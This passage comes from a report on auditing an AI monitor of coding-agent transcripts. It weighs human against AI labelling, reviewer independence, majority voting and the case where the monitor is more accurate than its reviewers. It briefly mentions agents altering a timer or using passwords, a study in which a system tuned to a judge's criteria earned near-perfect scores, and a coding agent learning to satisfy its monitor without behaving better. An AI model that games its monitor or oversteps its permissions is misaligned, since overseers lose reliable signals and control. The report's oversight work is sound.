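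The proposal comes with a working prototype but no study of people using it. The best evidence for the general idea comes from Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*. They used answers from a public competition for systems that search documents and write a response. For each query, they ranked the systems twice, once by human assessors' scores and once by an AI's. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the AI both wrote the nuggets and matched them to answers, the average tau was 0.49. When people edited the nuggets and the AI only matched them, it rose to 0.66. Agreement also improved when people had written the nuggets from scratch.

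That is a real improvement, but a tau of 0.66 still leaves many disagreements about particular answers. People spent about two and a half hours per query writing nuggets from scratch, and about one hour editing an AI's draft. Pradeep and colleagues suspect that the drafts anchored the editors, which would make the fully automatic scores look closer to human ones than they are. Matching nuggets to a transcript of several million tokens would be much harder than matching them to these answers, which were at most 400 words long.

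Some results suggest that people don't need to write the criteria. In *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), AI-written nuggets ranked systems in nearly the same order as human-written ones, with a correlation of 0.90. But the same AI judge matched both sets of nuggets to the answers, so any matching mistakes could have made the two rankings more alike. And in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), when an AI clarified the scoring instructions for a set of text summaries without using human labels, AI judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

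Good detailed criteria do seem to help. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a structured marking scheme brought every model's grades closer to the human graders' over 1,200 student answers, though the humans still agreed more with each other than with any model. A team also has to keep its criteria secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a system to write answers for the AI judge, and it earned nearly perfect scores when it had or could predict the human-written nuggets used for grading. A coding agent trained on its monitor's criteria could similarly learn to satisfy them without behaving better.

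### When using the same people makes sense

Many teams must choose between having their existing reviewers do the audit and having no audit. Labelling 1,434 transcripts would occupy one person full-time for nine weeks. A team of two can hardly spare someone for that long, let alone set up a separate panel.

Expertise can matter more than independence. The blind reviewers in the running example wrongly condemn 1% of acceptable transcripts, and their uncorrected audit puts the monitor's sensitivity at 45%. Suppose the company replaces them with outsiders who have no conflict of interest and are just as good at spotting bad transcripts, but who know the software less well and wrongly condemn 3% of acceptable ones. The uncorrected audit would then put the monitor's sensitivity at 27%, even further from the true 70%.

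Auditors who never work on the queue may also lose track of what agents do, and they miss the chance to refine their standards on new kinds of case. Having the same person do both jobs keeps the interpretation consistent, which is why the assessors in Pradeep's study matched answers against nuggets they had prepared themselves.

A small team can keep most of these advantages while removing some of the conflicts. Each reviewer labels cases that a colleague ruled on, working blind, while someone outside the team draws the sample and calculates the results. American bank regulators accepted a similar split when they let developers do some validation under independent review. The outsider might need only a few days. This arrangement can't correct a mistake that both reviewers share, so the outsider should spend part of that time checking a handful of the labels they agreed on against the written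 rules.

### When the monitor is more accurate than the reviewers

This report has so far treated human labels as more accurate than the monitor's, though not error-free. As monitors improve, that will stop being true for many kinds of case. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of AI graders for student writing, notes that if the AI graded more accurately than the human raters, its agreement with them would fall.

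In the running example, a perfect monitor would flag all 200 bad transcripts and nothing else. The blind reviewers' key lists 258 transcripts as bad, but only 160 of them are. Measured against this key, the perfect monitor would score 62% on sensitivity and 80% on precision. A monitor that reproduced all 138 of the reviewers' mistakes would score 100% on both, so tuning the perfect monitor to agree with the key would make it less accurate.

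High agreement with the reviewers doesn't show that the monitor is better than they are, either. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far AI responses endorsed what distressed users had said. The experts' kappa with each other was only 0.40, while AI judges reached at least 0.63 with the average of the experts' ratings. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the AI was better, because averaging cancels some of each expert's quirks and so makes the ratings easier to match.

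The same averaging can improve the answer key. If three blind reviewers label each transcript and the majority decides, they will catch about 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flag only 0.03% of the acceptable ones, as long as their mistakes are independent. A perfect monitor's apparent sensitivity would rise from 62% to 98%. Labelling 1,434 transcripts three times takes about 1,080 hours, and it would not remove mistakes that reviewers share.

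An option that takes less work is to have an expert examine every disagreement between the monitor and the reviewers, along with a random sample of their agreements. The sample avoids the bias of discrepant analysis, in which only disagreements are rechecked. Where possible, the expert should check specific evidence. If the monitor flags an agent for altering a timer, for example, the expert can look for the change in the code. People can often confirm a finding they would never have made themselves. Seeded cases are useful here too.

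If the monitor is very accurate, a team might ask reviewers deciding single cases to overrule it only when they can point to a definite mistake. In an audit, the same deference would hide any mistakes the monitor still made. Reviewers also need to keep auditing because agents change. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that an AI judge's validation expires as the systems it grades change, so each round of testing needs fresh human judgements. Dietz also acknowledges that people find it increasingly difficult to write tests whose answers an AI can't guess.

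Even if the monitor is more accurate, the company sets the rules. If the monitor flags the 50 password cases and the reviewers pass them, someone at the company still has to decide whether using the passwords was allowed.
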